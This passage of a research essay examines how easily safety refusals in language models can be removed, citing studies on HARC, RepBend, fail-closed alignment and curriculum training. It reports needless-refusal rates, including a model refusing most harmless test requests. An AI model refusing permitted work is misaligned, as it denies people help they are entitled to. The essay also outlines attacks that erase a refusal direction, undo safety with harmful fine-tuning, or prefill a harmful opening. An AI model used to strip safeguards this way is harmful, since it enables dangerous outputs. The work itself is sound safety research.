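Developers can benefit when refusal is easy to edit. Steering the preference-trained Gemma away from refusal reduced its needless refusals from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a marginal increase in harmful answers. A company that keeps its weights private can make this correction without letting outsiders do the same. If it releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can steer the model even further from refusal. Developers of open-weight models might therefore prefer refusals that are hard to edit, even if they then have to retrain a model to fix its mistakes.

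### Tying refusal to the recognition of harm

Developers could also deepen refusal by making it follow more reliably from the model's recognition of harm. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, while harmless requests activate neither. They did the same for activations during the reply, so that a model could respond to harm it had missed in the request.

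They compared the result with other training methods applied to Llama 3.1 8B, including circuit breaking and RepBend, which also changes the model's activations on unsafe text. They then fine-tuned each model on harmful examples to see how soon it became unsafe.

| Training method | Average harmfulness under attack (0 to 1) | Harmless requests refused | Harmful examples needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
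| Imitating refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | About 160 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | About 160 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.120 | 11.3% | About 400 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | Not undone |

Resistance to fine-tuning seems a poor measure of depth. It would rank RepBend as the deepest method and HARC as no deeper than imitation, even though HARC was by far the best at refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. RepBend's safety survived fine-tuning because the model refused almost everything. Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's fragility to how little of the activation space it changes, which also helps it preserve other abilities.

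Most of HARC's reduction in needless refusals came from the part of its training that kept the model's replies to harmless requests close to the original model's. Adding this part to plain imitation reduced needless refusals from 23.9% to 6.5%, and linking the harm and refusal directions reduced them further, to 3.5%. The link did more to protect against attacks, lowering average harmfulness on three of them from 0.233 to 0.120.

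HARC also depends on what the model already recognises as harmful, because the researchers write that it strengthens an existing harm signal rather than building a new one. An attack that disguised requests as code produced little harm signal, and HARC reduced the attack's harmfulness score only from 0.350 to 0.290. Refusal can therefore follow a model's judgement of harm more closely even if that judgement doesn't improve.

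Chua and colleagues don't report what happens when someone erases the refusal direction from a HARC model, but a simple calculation suggests one effect. Suppose an activation lies entirely along the harmfulness direction, and the cosine similarity between that direction and the refusal direction is *c*. After ablation,

share of the harm signal that remains = 1 − c²

At a similarity of 0.1, as in Llama 2, removing the refusal direction leaves 99% of the harm signal. If training raised the similarity to 0.8, only 36% would remain, so removal would also erase much of the model's recognition of harm. Removal could still stop the model from refusing, and the edited model might be more dangerous because less information about harm would reach its later layers.

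### Recognition that outlasts refusal

Other evidence suggests that the link between recognition and refusal breaks more easily than recognition itself. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with Qi and colleagues' method for teaching models to refuse partway through a harmful answer. When the researchers supplied 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused to continue 90% of the time. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on everyday instructions, it refused only 10% of the time.

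The researchers also fine-tuned the ordinary chat version of Gemma and monitored its activations at an inserted assistant marker. Their classifier still caught more than 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps on everyday instructions, and about 90% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Much of the information about harm remained in the activations, although the fine-tuning had made the model less likely to act on it.

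The signal was clear only at the inserted marker. At the latest word of the reply, activations for harmful and harmless answers became harder to tell apart as the reply grew longer. The model may therefore assess what it has written only when the marker prompts it to, in which case the assessment doesn't guide the reply as the model writes. Chua and colleagues found a harm signal in ordinary replies, but they averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens, which could reveal a pattern too faint to detect at any one token.

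### Resistance without better judgement

A refusal is resistant if it is hard to remove, and deep, in the sense that matters to the decision reading, if it depends on a good judgement about the request. Developers can make refusals more resistant without making them deeper, and some defences are designed to do this.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* trains a model in rounds. In each round, the researchers find a direction whose removal stops refusals, block it and those found in earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without them. This gives the model several independent ways to refuse, but it doesn't show that the safety training is less superficial. A model that refuses whenever it sees certain words would also be harder to disable if it had several copies of its word list, and it would still refuse a vet's legitimate question containing one of those words.

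*INSEP* (2026) instead makes harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart along the direction that an attacker would calculate, so refusal has to depend on some other structure in the activations. This could make the direction much less useful to an attacker, but it doesn't make the model any better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Depth in the sense of reaching beyond the first few words can also increase on its own. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started with models from which someone had already removed refusal, and retrained them on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Presenting the pairs in stages, from easy to hard, worked better than presenting the same pairs in random order. To see how far into a reply the effect reached, they measured

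suppression = log(probability of the next unsafe token before training) − log(its probability after training)

Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with random order, meaning an unsafe token was about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with the staged order, meaning it was about 8,000 times less likely. In Qwen3 8B, the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening fell from 60.0% to 23.5%.

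The staged order may have improved the models' judgement too. They gave fewer harmful answers about subjects that were rare in training, and still answered almost all harmless requests. On malware, for example, the rate of harmful answers fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. But Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the new refusals were harder to remove by erasing a direction.

A model with deliberative alignment can also be highly resistant and still have poor judgement. About a quarter of the requests in Yamaguchi and colleagues' main dataset came from a test for needless refusals. Since gpt-oss refused 93.4% of a random sample from that dataset, it must have refused most of the requests from that test.

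A fair test of the prediction would compare models that differ in judgement but have similar redundancy. Nguyen and colleagues' two imitation-trained versions of Gemma would be a good start, because they learned from the same prompts but differ greatly in how often they refuse harmless requests. Models trained to draw on more moral content, as Reblitz-Richardson proposes, could also be compared. Researchers would need to put equal effort into finding a direction for each model, check for backup signals, and remove random directions of matched size. If refusal were still harder to remove cleanly from the models with better judgement, easy removal would be some evidence of shallow training.
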